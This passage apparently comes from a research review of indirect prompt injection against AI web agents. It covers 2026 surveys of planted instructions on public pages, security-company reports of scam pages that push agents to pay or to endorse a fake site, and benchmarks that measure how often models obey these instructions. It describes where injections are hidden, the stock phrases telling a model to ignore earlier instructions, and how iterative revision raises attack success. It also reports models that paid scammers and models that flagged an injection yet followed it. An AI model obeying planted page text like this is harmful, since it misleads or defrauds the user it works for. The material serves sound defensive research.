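Researchers wrote nearly all the attacks described so far and ran them on test pages or with test accounts. In 2026, several groups searched the public web for instructions planted by other people and found thousands. Most are crude, and most seem to target programs that collect pages in bulk rather than agents working for one person. There is much less evidence that any of them has harmed a user.

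### A search for known phrases

Khodayari and colleagues published the largest search for hidden instructions in April 2026. Their main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 crawl, which came to 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is a named server, so a company's shop and its help pages may count as two.) They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan internet addresses and can therefore find servers that no web page links to.

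The researchers searched for fixed phrases because running a language model over so many pages would have cost too much. They took the phrases from earlier studies and reported attacks, then swapped in synonyms to make 3,963 variants. Many were ways of telling a model to forget its earlier instructions. The search produced 31,206 matches.

A match alone is weak evidence of an injection, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers read the text around the matches, judging recurring ones in groups and the rest one by one. They kept a match only if the text served as an instruction to an AI system. This left 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts, and included 43% of the matches from Common Crawl.

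Khodayari and colleagues accepted all matches in response headers without this check, reasoning that such a phrase has no ordinary use there. That is plausible, since people don't publish tutorials in headers, but it means that about half the final count was never inspected.

Only the Common Crawl results can show how common these instructions are, because the researchers found the Censys and Shodan pages by searching for the instructions' phrases. Common Crawl yielded 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages (about one page in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one host in 87,000). The rate was lowest among the 10,000 most popular sites and highest among those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job boards, shops and web hosting companies had relatively high rates even near the top of the ranking, while banks and airlines had low ones.

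The true number is higher because a phrase search misses instructions in other wordings or languages, encoded text, and words inside images. It would have missed the note in EIA, which only told the agent where to type a name. Common Crawl also lacks most pages behind a login, and it can't contain pages that a server sends only to AI agents.

Khodayari and colleagues searched largely for phrases that tell the model outright to drop its task, so subtle instructions had little chance of entering the sample. This shaped their finding that 99% of the instances give such an order, and their conclusion that subtle persuasion is rare.

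### Where the instructions are

| Hiding place | Instances | Share of all instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 51% | 1,648 |
| Page elements | 4,608 | 30% | 330 |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | 76 |
| Comments | 675 | 4% | 48 |
| Metadata | 221 | 1% | 68 |

The most common hiding place is the HTTP response headers, which most web agents never read because few harnesses pass the server's raw response to the model. Nearly all the instructions found in headers use two made-up header names, X-AI and X-LLM, which have no function in a browser. Instructions in structured data are more likely to reach a model, at least one that reads full HTML.

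Khodayari and colleagues give two figures for the share of instructions that are hidden, 70% and 87%. The lower figure includes only the 10,779 instances in headers, structured data, comments and metadata, which browsers never display. The higher figure adds instances in page elements that are hidden by styling. The researchers checked the pages containing the 4,608 page-element instances in a browser in January 2026 and found 2,703 hidden this way and 236 visible.

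Both percentages are shares of all 15,387 instances. Of the hidden instructions alone, 80% are in places that browsers never display, though one sentence in the paper's conclusions could be read as saying 70%. The 15,387 instances include 1,669 that the researchers could not classify, because the page no longer loaded or the text was gone. Excluding those raises the share of instructions that were hidden from 87% to 98%.

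That last figure may be too high, because the survey's strict contrast threshold counts some readable text as hidden. It also counts text outside the visible part of the window, which a visitor might be able to scroll to. The survey recorded low contrast in 2,397 instances and text outside the window in 1,802, often together with other hiding methods. The 70% figure does not depend on these judgements.

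### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped instructions with similar meanings and labelled each group by hand. Many instructions received more than one label, so the counts below add up to 20,249.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
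| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions (8,469 cases) are requests for random numbers, endless repetition or other useless output. Another 157 contain commands that would delete files or databases if an agent could run them and did.

The instructions that protect content forbid AI companies to train on a page or reuse somebody's profile. Those that detect bots usually tell an AI system to include a particular word in its reply, which reveals that a program filled in the form or wrote the job application. A smaller group of 598 instructions, on 18 hosts, tells the agent to open a certain address, where the site's owner can record the visit.

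Promotion includes praise for products, demands for a positive review and requests to cite a page as the authority on its subject. Only 48 instances promote a job candidate. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the system's standing instructions and four target secrets such as access keys.

### Which of them are malicious

Site operators placed 9,731 of the 12,075 instances from Common Crawl, or 81%. People who publish on someone else's platform, for example by posting a job advertisement, placed 2,124. The remaining 220 came from ordinary comments and posts, but these were spread over 81 of the 285 affected hosts, or 28%. WASP assumes this last kind of attacker, who has only a user account.

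Operators have every right to write on their own sites, and many of these instructions look like protests against companies that copy pages without asking. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two overlap. In one of their examples, which is both sabotage and a copyright notice, the operator asks for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

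Scammers operate their own sites, so knowing that a site's operator wrote an instruction doesn't show whether it is malicious. A more useful test is who would be harmed if a model obeyed it. A demand to praise a product misleads the person who asked for advice, and stolen keys or deleted files harm whoever runs the agent. Promotion, data theft and destructive commands together make up at most 1,691 instances, or 11% of the total. Many of these can be called malicious, although some of the commands are probably jokes.

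The other instructions can also harm users. A blogger may want to feed nonsense to a company that collects training data, but a reader who asks an agent to summarise the blog could get the nonsense instead. Someone who lets an agent fill in job applications could miss out on a job because of a bot check. The employer has a fair reason for the check, and most people would not call it an attack.

### Copied wording and old pages

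The 15,387 instances come from 363 templates, or sets of nearly identical texts, and 54 of these templates account for 95% of the instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

Because the same instruction is often copied across many pages, the totals overstate how many people are involved. Five of the ten most widespread templates each appear on only one or two hosts, but together they account for 4,274 instances, 28% of the total. A site operator can create hundreds of instances by adding one line to a shared page layout. About a third of the promotion category comes from a single site, where some 540 pages carry an instruction for AI systems to treat the site as the authority.

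The number of hosts is also misleading. The survey found one template, an instruction to repeat a fixed text forever, on 1,018 hosts, half of all those affected. The X-LLM header appears on 1,017 hosts, so these are probably the same servers, perhaps with one shared configuration. Only 285 affected hosts were in Common Crawl, so most of these servers must have come from Censys or Shodan.

To learn how old the instructions were, the researchers looked up the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of websites. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an instruction. The share was 77% at six months and 66% at a year.

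These percentages show that many of the instructions are old, but they don't show that two-thirds of planted instructions last a year. The sample included only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it left out pages whose owners had already removed theirs. By January 2026, 34% of the instructions in page elements had disappeared, partly because job listings had closed and forms had changed. Some of these may still have been there but not shown to an automated browser, although the researchers reloaded the pages in an ordinary browser window to check.

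### Google's scan of the same archive

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. Its researchers looked for common phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. As in the larger survey, most of the initial phrase matches were educational material about prompt injection.

Google found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI systems stay away. One site tried to waste AI readers' resources by luring them to a page that sends endless text. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Google considers this benign, but noted that the same technique would be harmful if the added text were false.

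The malicious category consisted of attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google found few attempts at theft and no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Most of the people who wrote the malicious instructions seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks. The commands to delete a user's files were so simple that Google thought they were unlikely to succeed.

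Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so this could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Two snapshots three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend, especially because the pages in the archive change from one crawl to the next. Google expects more and better attacks because a misled agent can now do more for an attacker, and because attackers can automate their work with AI.

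Both searches found that most planted instructions are unsophisticated. But the searches are not independent, because both used Common Crawl and started from well-known phrases. Both would have missed a careful attacker who avoided those phrases.

### Advertisements and payment links

Security companies look for criminals, so their examples are more serious. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The page's creator hid them in many ways, including tiny text, off-screen text and text that a script assembled after the page loaded, and labelled the methods in the code.

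Unit 42 reported this page in December 2025 and believes it is the first real case of its kind. It knows of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past an ad checker in actual use. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's researchers found scripts on its own platform with instructions meant to mislead its detection systems. In both cases, the intended target was an AI system that screens content for a company, not a web agent working for a user.

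Unit 42 describes twelve further cases, four of which involve payments. One page instructs an agent to buy a subscription, another to make a donation, a third to order running shoes, and a fourth to send $5,000 through a payment service. Instructions on other pages tell agents to provide a company's contact list, write a glowing review of a spa, or give a favourable verdict on a job candidate.

The severity ratings in that report are based on the action requested, so they are not evidence that any agent obeyed. A hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database is rated critical, while a request to print "cabbage" five million times is rated low. Google would probably have classed the database instruction among the experiments and pranks that it expected to fail.

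Visible text is also far more common in Unit 42's data than in Khodayari and colleagues' survey. Visible plain text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods Unit 42 recorded, ahead of text in HTML attributes at 19.8% and elements hidden by styling at 16.9%. Khodayari and colleagues classified only 236 of their 15,387 instances as visible. Part of this gap comes from response headers, which account for half of their instances but are not among Unit 42's delivery methods. Different definitions of "visible" may explain more of it. Two of Unit 42's visible examples are in page footers, and a test based on the visible part of the window could have counted such text as hidden. The two groups also collected their pages differently, and Unit 42 gives percentages without totals, so its figures can't be used to estimate how common visible or hidden instructions are on the web.

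In a visible note at the start of its own article, Unit 42 asks AI agents to treat the page as educational, ignore the commands quoted in it, and not follow certain links. These instructions apply whatever the agent's user has asked for, and are meant to protect that user.

### Two scam campaigns and a test with 26 models

In the summer of 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns that the security company had found. The first used a site posing as documentation for a Python software library. The site's owner had filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help with the library would find it. In structured data and off-screen text, the owner claimed that fixing an error required a $3 developer licence, and gave a payment link. The page also took payment in cryptocurrency, then displayed a worthless access key.

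Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar website, on subjects including restaurant bookings, visas and trainers. The trainers site is the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had reported in March, so the two companies' cases overlap. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, also inferred organised tooling from templates it saw on several sites, though neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. The GitHub account is stronger evidence of organisation than shared wording, which unrelated people can copy.

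To see whether the scam could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit and told it to work independently, which made payment easier than in a product that asks its user first.

The test doesn't show that the hidden text caused the payments. A person who opens the site sees the same offer and the same two ways to pay, so a model might have paid because of the visible page. Zscaler doesn't report testing the page without the hidden text.

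The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers hid text telling AI systems that the fake address was the official one and should rank first for searches about DeBank. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. A false claim about a site's identity, hidden or not, is hard to reject without something to compare it with.

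These results come from a test with no real money, though Zscaler calls them "measurable real-world impact". The evidence from outside the test is weaker. The cryptocurrency account named on the first site had received payments, but all were larger than the 0.0012 ether the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. They therefore don't show that anyone paid this site. Amit Banker, the company's director of security research, suggested to SC Media that the scammers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's usual spending limit.

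A later entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), has a machine-written summary stating that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report documents none. Anyone counting real victims from incident databases would need to check each entry against its source.

### Response headers a year later

Half the instances in the October 2025 data came from HTTP headers, which *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined again. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. She scanned 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, for any header written for an AI system.

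She found such headers on 7,959 sites. On 7,271 of them, the header only pointed to another resource, most often llms.txt, a file that describes a site to AI systems. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. A few of the rest contained instructions for real actions, which only an agent with access to a command line or a database could carry out.

Andrews's count of 30 sites is much lower than the earlier survey's 1,648 hosts with header instructions, mostly because the researchers looked in different places. At least 1,363 of those hosts came only from Censys or Shodan, which Andrews did not use, and were absent from the survey's Common Crawl results. She also read a smaller part of a crawl. Her result suggests that header instructions are very rare on the sites that an ordinary crawl reaches, but it doesn't show that they became rarer during the year.

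It also shows that automatic detection would be hard. Another 1,709 sites had headers that matched her AI keywords but were not meant for AI systems, and a detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them. Even among sites whose headers do address AI systems, fewer than one in 250 was attempting an injection.

Headers can reach some agents in everyday work. In October 2026, Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that the model saw her test headers even when it was only checking whether a site was online. By default, the models did not act on the headers. When the user had told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs.

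Few attackers seem to have put instructions in llms.txt files so far, though these are an obvious target because agents may read them for guidance. A companion scan by Signals Corps found injection attempts in two of 113,457 such files. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* found only a few attempts in 584,107 files, and a plugin had generated two-thirds of those files.

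## 2026: how often models obey the hidden instructions found on real pages

Most instructions that people plant on public pages are crude, but they may still work, so Khodayari and colleagues tested some of those they had found. They chose one page at random for each distinct instruction and drew 100 of those pages. They then asked 13 models to summarise each page, and read every reply to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead.

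Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The first three were plain text, which the researchers extracted with Beautiful Soup, a common software library; the page's HTML; and the server's raw response, including its headers. The fourth was a snapshot, or text outline, of the rendered page, made with Playwright, a tool that controls a browser. According to Playwright's *Aria snapshots*, such snapshots represent the page's accessibility tree.

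The models obeyed the hidden instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The table breaks these runs down by page representation, with counts calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Page representation | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that failed | Obedience with failed runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 51 of 1,300 (3.9%) | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| HTML | 14 of 1,300 (1.1%) | 20.3% | 1.4% |
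| Snapshot | 14 of 1,300 (1.1%) | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 2 of 1,300 (0.2%) | 25.8% | 0.2% |

Every model received the same 100 instructions, so a few effective ones may account for many of the 81 successes. The sample also gave an instruction from a single page the same weight as one copied across thousands, so the rates don't measure how often a model would obey on a randomly chosen affected page.

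### Failed runs

Most failures happened because HTML and raw responses were too long for some of the models. A model that fails before it writes a summary has not resisted anything, and a model with room for more text might read the same page and obey. For HTML, about 264 of the 1,300 runs failed. Leaving them out gives:

14 ÷ (1,300 − 264) = 14 ÷ 1,036 ≈ 1.4%

This calculation assumes that the models would have obeyed as often in the failed runs as in the completed ones. That is doubtful, because the smallest models had the most trouble with long pages and were also the most obedient. However, the failures are unlikely to explain the whole gap between HTML and plain text. To close it, the models would have had to obey in 37 of the 264 failed runs, or 14%, and even the small models obeyed in only 8.0% of their plain-text runs.

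### What the markup may reveal

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the markup, which can show a model that a passage is hidden and so make it less likely to obey. Plain text lacks that clue. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and the four forms also differed in other ways.

Some instructions may never have reached the models. On the bug tracker Launchpad, a developer of Beautiful Soup explains that its text extraction leaves out comments, scripts and stylesheets by default. This would also remove structured data, which is often inside a script element. Neither plain text nor HTML includes the response headers. Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 instructions survived each conversion.

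In the researchers' full collection, only about 30% of instances were in page elements, where text extraction is most likely to pick them up. If the sample had the same share, only 30 instructions would have reached the models as plain text, and the 51 successes would come from 390 runs, a rate of 13%. The sample's actual share could be quite different, because the researchers sampled distinct instructions instead of instances. Still, 3.9% probably understates how often models obey instructions they actually receive.

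Models obeyed less often with HTML than with plain text, and missing text can't explain this because the HTML contained everything in the plain text. Missing text could explain the low rate for accessibility-tree snapshots, which leave out many of the places where instructions can be hidden.

Length is another possible explanation. HTML is much longer than the text inside it, so a planted sentence makes up a smaller part of what the model reads, and the model may overlook it. Testing plain text padded with harmless words to the length of the HTML would help separate the two explanations.

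The results for raw responses are also hard to explain by markup alone. The models obeyed only twice with raw responses, compared with 14 times with HTML, even though a raw response contains the same HTML along with the page's headers. The extra length or the way the researchers packaged the response may have made the difference, but the numbers are small.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a later benchmark, *BrowseSafe++*, from injections on pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. They avoided the problem of missing text by checking that each instruction appeared in the HTML, the accessibility tree, a screenshot and Markdown, a simple text format that drops most of a page's code.

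Models asked to detect these injections missed more of them in Markdown, which suggests that markup helps a model recognise an attack. The share they caught fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for some kinds, such as instructions to adopt a new role, but by only 4 points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions. Nearly all the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection try to override the model's task, so markup may have helped less with those. The benchmark compared how often models detected injections in each format, but not how often they obeyed them. Its injections also had to be visible in the screenshot, so it can't show how much signs of hiding help models recognise an attack.

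### Small, large and closed models

Khodayari and colleagues divided the open models into three groups by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The two closed models were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, whose makers don't publish their sizes. The counts below again come from rounded percentages and may be off by one or two.

| Model group | Obeyed with plain text | Obeyed with other forms | Runs that failed | Runs in which the model flagged the instruction |
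|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3 models) | 24 of 300 (8.0%) | 26 of 900 (2.9%) | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (5 models) | 12 of 500 (2.4%) | 0 of 1,500 | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (3 models) | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 4 of 900 (0.4%) | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed (2 models) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 0 of 600 | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Small models account for 26 of the 30 successes outside plain text. The medium and closed models obeyed only when they received plain text, so the form of the page mattered for them too.

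The large models obeyed more often than the medium ones and flagged fewer instructions, so size alone doesn't explain the results. The large group includes Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, while three of the five medium models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, from 2026. Newer training may have made the medium models more resistant. Each group also has only two to five models, so one unusual model could change a group's rate considerably.

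### Flagging an instruction and obeying it anyway

The last column of the table counts replies in which the model pointed out the planted instruction. A model could also resist the instruction without mentioning it. The closed models flagged the instruction in 201 of their 800 runs and obeyed it in five. They completed about 560 other runs without mentioning or following the instruction, although in some of those runs it may have been missing from the input.

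Models flagged the instruction as malicious in 838 runs and still complied in six of them (0.7%), compared with 1.7% of the runs without a flag. This difference doesn't show that flagging protects a model, because the models that flag most may just be better at resisting. In the six runs, some replies switched to German or took on the style that the instruction demanded, and others gave the requested output along with a warning about the page.

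The gap between recognising an injection and resisting it was much larger in *BrowseSafe++*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages in two tests. In one, the model had to say whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it worked as an agent with the user's accounts and tools, and was told to finish the user's task without pausing for confirmation. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of these the same model had flagged the page in the detection test.

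That percentage probably overstates how often the models recognised what they went on to obey. Some models flagged pages almost indiscriminately, and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised a false alarm on about two-thirds of clean pages. The researchers had also used three models to decide which pages contained injections, so instructions that models find hard to recognise were less likely to enter the benchmark. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is more convincing because the model wrongly flagged only 3.8% of clean pages in Markdown. It both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8% of the attacked pages.

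*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a study of smaller open models, offers a possible explanation. The models played a customer service agent and received both ordinary questions and attacks. In Qwen3-4B, a simple classifier could tell from activity in the early layers whether an attack was present. Intervening on those layers hardly ever changed whether the model complied, and only interventions from layer 19 onwards had a noticeable effect. Recognising an attack and deciding whether to comply thus seem to be separate steps in this model. However, the attacks came in the user's own messages, and the result may not apply to attacks hidden in web pages or to much larger models.

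The difference is a reason for developers to use a separate detector instead of relying on the agent to act when it identifies something suspicious.

### Found instructions and purpose-built ones

Laboratory attacks on web agents have succeeded far more often than the hidden instructions found on real pages. AdvAgent's texts worked in over 97% of cases, and the strings that Johnson and colleagues generated worked at least 83% of the time on each of five sites. In late 2026, Wu and colleagues reported a 36% success rate for purpose-built injections against agents running on Claude Opus 4.5.

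The choice of task explains only part of this. Verma and Yadav also asked models to summarise pages, and their hidden instructions succeeded 29% and 16% of the time. But their example, an instruction to write like a pirate, is easy to follow in a summary. Many of the instructions found on real pages require actions that a model without tools can't take, so its summary could at most falsely say that it had complied. Khodayari and colleagues print examples that include instructions to stream a song billions of times, send an email or run a command.

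Hidden instructions in the WIPI tests also worked far less often without emphatic text around them. Most instructions found on real pages have no such text beyond a stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions, which developers have probably trained newer models to resist. The studies also tested different models. Verma and Yadav used two open models from 2024 and 2025, while Khodayari and colleagues used 13, including some newer ones but none from Anthropic or Google.

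*BrowseSafe++* provides a more direct comparison, because the agents, tasks and attacker's goals stayed the same while the instructions changed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each, starting with the original injection. If it failed, other models revised it based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total. The original injections achieved the attacker's goal in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. With revision, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% for the other five.

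Instructions found on real pages are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. Some of the increase may come from the additional attempts alone, since the original injection was tried only once.

The original injections were also much easier to catch than revised ones. A small detector that the researchers trained on this kind of page blocked 94.5% of the pages carrying the original injections. When the attacker could revise the injection, attacks on an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 84% of tasks with the detector and 94% without it.

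These results mostly concern visible injection. Only about 8% of the benchmark's injections are in places such as comments, attributes or hidden text, and all of them had to appear in the screenshot. The same revision might make structural injections more successful, but *BrowseSafe++* doesn't measure that.

### From summaries to actions

Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that writing one summary is very different from completing a task on the web, and that agents could be more or less susceptible than their results suggest. They measured whether planted text changed a model's reply, but not whether it would influence an agent's later actions. Their experiment also doesn't show what would have happened if a model had had the tools that some instructions called for.

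In *BrowseSafe++*, some of the adapted attacks were meant only to change the agent's answer, while others were meant to change something in its test environment, such as a file or a message. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded in 41% of tasks and the second in 8%. The rates were 81% and 29% for GPT-5.5, and 97% and 91% for Kimi K2. How often a model can be made to give a wrong answer is therefore an unreliable guide to how often it can be made to misuse its tools.

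The definition of obedience also affects the measured rate. In the test with 15 models, Chen, Zhang and colleagues counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone. By that standard, Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages. In the test that counted an injection as successful only if it achieved the attacker's goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 2% of tasks.

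As with EIA, agents often completed the user's task even when an attack succeeded. In the tests with the detector, they did so in 182 of the 194 attacks that changed something in their environment.

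## Late 2026: how the software around the model changes the result

Most studies so far have changed the model and the harness (the software around the model) together, so they couldn't show which of the two made an agent easy to mislead. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested the two separately in *Harness Matters* by running six open-source harnesses with each of seven models. On average across the same models, injection attacks succeeded in 49% of cases in one harness and 8% in another.

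### Six harnesses and seven models

*Harness Matters* also covers deceptive page designs and harmful requests from users. Its 158 injection tasks use pages adapted from EIA, the 2024 study of false form fields. The attacker wants the agent to download a suspicious file, enter private information such as a card number, or grant a permission such as camera access.

The researchers used six placements for the injected text: visible form text, form text hidden by styling, an ARIA attribute, a web address displayed on the page, the target of a link, and a long passage of otherwise harmless content. The appendix lists these placements without their success rates, so readers can't tell whether hidden instructions worked better than visible ones. The researchers presumably have the data to compare them, since every agent faced both kinds.

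Scripts on the test pages recorded what each agent clicked and typed. This let the researchers score all agents the same way, including commercial ones whose internal logs they couldn't see. They ran each harness at its recommended settings. When they repeated the whole benchmark three times with two of the models, the results had an average standard deviation of only 1.73 percentage points.

The success rates exclude cases in which an agent carries out neither the attack nor its harmless counterpart, so that inability isn't counted as resistance. If the attack is meant to trick the agent into downloading a file, for example, the counterpart is a direct request to download it.

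This correction makes a large difference for the harness Agent-E. Across all three kinds of attack, only 61% of its cases counted, compared with 85% for Skyvern 2.0. Without the correction, many attacks that Agent-E was unable to carry out would have been recorded as attacks it resisted.

*WebTrap Park* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) had scored agents without such a correction, counting every failed attack as a sign of security. With GPT-4o, SeeAct scored 76% and came second of four harnesses. In *Harness Matters*, SeeAct with GPT-4o resisted 57% of attacks and came fifth of six. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the correction may explain only part of the difference in results.

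The correction is imperfect because a successful attack always counts, even if the agent fails the harmless counterpart. Suppose an agent fails the counterparts of 40 tasks out of 100, and attacks succeed in 5 of those 40 tasks and in 15 of the other 60. The study's formula gives 20 ÷ 65, or 31%. Counting only the 60 tasks whose counterparts the agent completed would give 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The formula can therefore make a harness whose agent often fails harmless tasks look somewhat more vulnerable than it is. Wu and colleagues relabelled the excluded cases in extreme ways to check whether those cases could explain the differences between harnesses, and the differences remained statistically significant.

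The table gives the success rates for the injection tasks.

| Agent | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | Average of seven | 49.44% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | Average of seven | 40.55% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | Average of seven | 39.79% |
| Browser Use, text only | Average of seven | 35.38% |
| Agent-E | Average of seven | 25.16% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | Average of seven | 8.04% |
| Claude Computer Use | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.67% |
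| Gemini Computer Use | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.29% |

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL (30 and 235 billion parameters). Averaged over the six harnesses, their rates ranged only from 28% for the smaller Qwen model to 38% for GPT-5.1. The choice of harness made a much larger difference than the choice of model, even excluding the unusually low result for Skyvern 1.0.

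Newer models resisted injection no better than older ones in these harnesses. Injection succeeded in 36% of cases with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was much better at refusing harmful requests made directly by the user. It complied in 6% of those cases, compared with 32% for GPT-4o.

Which model resisted attacks best also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant on average across all three kinds of attack, but in Agent-E it resisted 75% of attacks while GPT-4o resisted 84%. In Skyvern 2.0, GPT-4o resisted only 43%. A developer therefore can't assume that the model ranked safest overall will be the safest in a particular product.

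Skyvern 2.0 completed more tasks than any other harness, but its injection rate was about five times that of Skyvern 1.0. Version 2.0 divides planning among several model roles and uses a model to turn plans into browser actions, while version 1.0 uses a single planner and fixed rules. The study didn't test these differences separately, so it can't show which of them caused the increase.

The two commercial agents had lower rates than all the open-source harnesses except Skyvern 1.0. Their makers supply both the model and the software around it, so either could explain the lower rates. The two agents differ by about two percentage points, which is too little to rank them with at most 158 cases each. Claude Computer Use ran on the October 2025 version of Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful browser attacks on the newer Claude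 Opus 5.

A more elaborate harness does not necessarily protect an agent. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks in Android apps, reran its 142 tasks with the model Qwen3.5-397B in a second harness, which had separate parts for planning, acting, checking actions and taking notes. Excluding 14 failed runs, attacks succeeded at least partly in 52% of the remaining 128 (57 fully and 10 partly). The test didn't include harnesses that require the user's approval for risky actions.

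### Pages without injected text

Some of the injection tasks in *Harness Matters* contained no injected text. The page still made the unsafe action possible, for example by including a card number field in a form where it didn't belong, but contained no instruction to take it. The researchers included these pages to see what agents would do without an instruction from the attacker.

SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.00% of cases on these pages, compared with 49.37% on pages with injected text. In one example from the logs, a form for choosing courses included a credit-card field. An agent could fill it in as an ordinary part of the form, although choosing a course didn't require a card number.

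A success rate is often taken as the effect of an injection, but the effect is the difference between two rates:

effect of the injected text = success rate with the text − success rate without it

For SeeAct, this gives 49.37 − 50.00 = −0.63 percentage points. SeeAct did what the attacker wanted on about half the pages with injected text, but on average the text made no measurable difference, so it would be wrong to say that it caused half of the runs to fail.

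The small negative result doesn't show that injected text protects an agent. If the researchers divided the tasks evenly among their five types of wording, one of which was no injected text, about 32 pages had none. Seven models would then have made at most about 220 runs on those pages, and chance alone could shift a 50% rate by around 6.5 points in either direction.

The average could also hide opposite effects. Wu and colleagues concluded from the logs that an obvious phrase, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, sometimes made the model refuse. Other injected texts may have led it to take an action it would otherwise have avoided. On pages without text, the model had no suspicious phrase to react to, and the harness didn't check whether the user's task required the action.

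The control pages also had a misplaced card field, which is suspicious by itself and which a dishonest site could use to collect card numbers. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding the text to a page that already has such a field, not to an ordinary honest page.

How much this matters for other studies depends on what the attacker wanted. An agent told to buy Microsoft shares would hardly ever buy NVIDIA shares by accident, so AdvAgent's high success rates must come mostly from its hidden text. The effect of the text is less certain when the attacker's goal resembles a normal step, such as filling in a field or paying for a licence. In EIA, for example, the copied field worked much better above the real one than below it, so a copy without the misleading note might also have received some of the user's data.

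*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides separate evidence that agents can leak private data without an injection. The researchers built malicious test sites in hundreds of page types and styles, with thirty ways of obtaining private data. The sites contained no hidden text, injected instructions or manipulative design. The researchers tested twelve recent models in three harnesses. Even advanced agents explicitly told not to share private data gave it to the sites, and classifiers had difficulty recognising the sites as malicious.

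*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* isolated the effect of hidden text by giving five models each of 43 attacks found on GitHub twice, once as written and once without its HTML comments. An action counted as obedience only if the hidden text had caused it. The run without comments also simulated a platform that strips them before an agent reads a post.

### Where the attacks stopped

Wu and colleagues used the open-source agents' logs to find where attacks failed. They divided each turn into reading the page, planning the next step and carrying it out in the browser. For each attack an agent resisted, they looked for the last point at which the agent stopped passing the attacker's goal to the next stage. A fixed rule checked what the agent had read, and GPT-4o judged the stages that required interpretation. In a sample of 300, the automatic labels matched human reviewers' labels 98.67%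 of the time.

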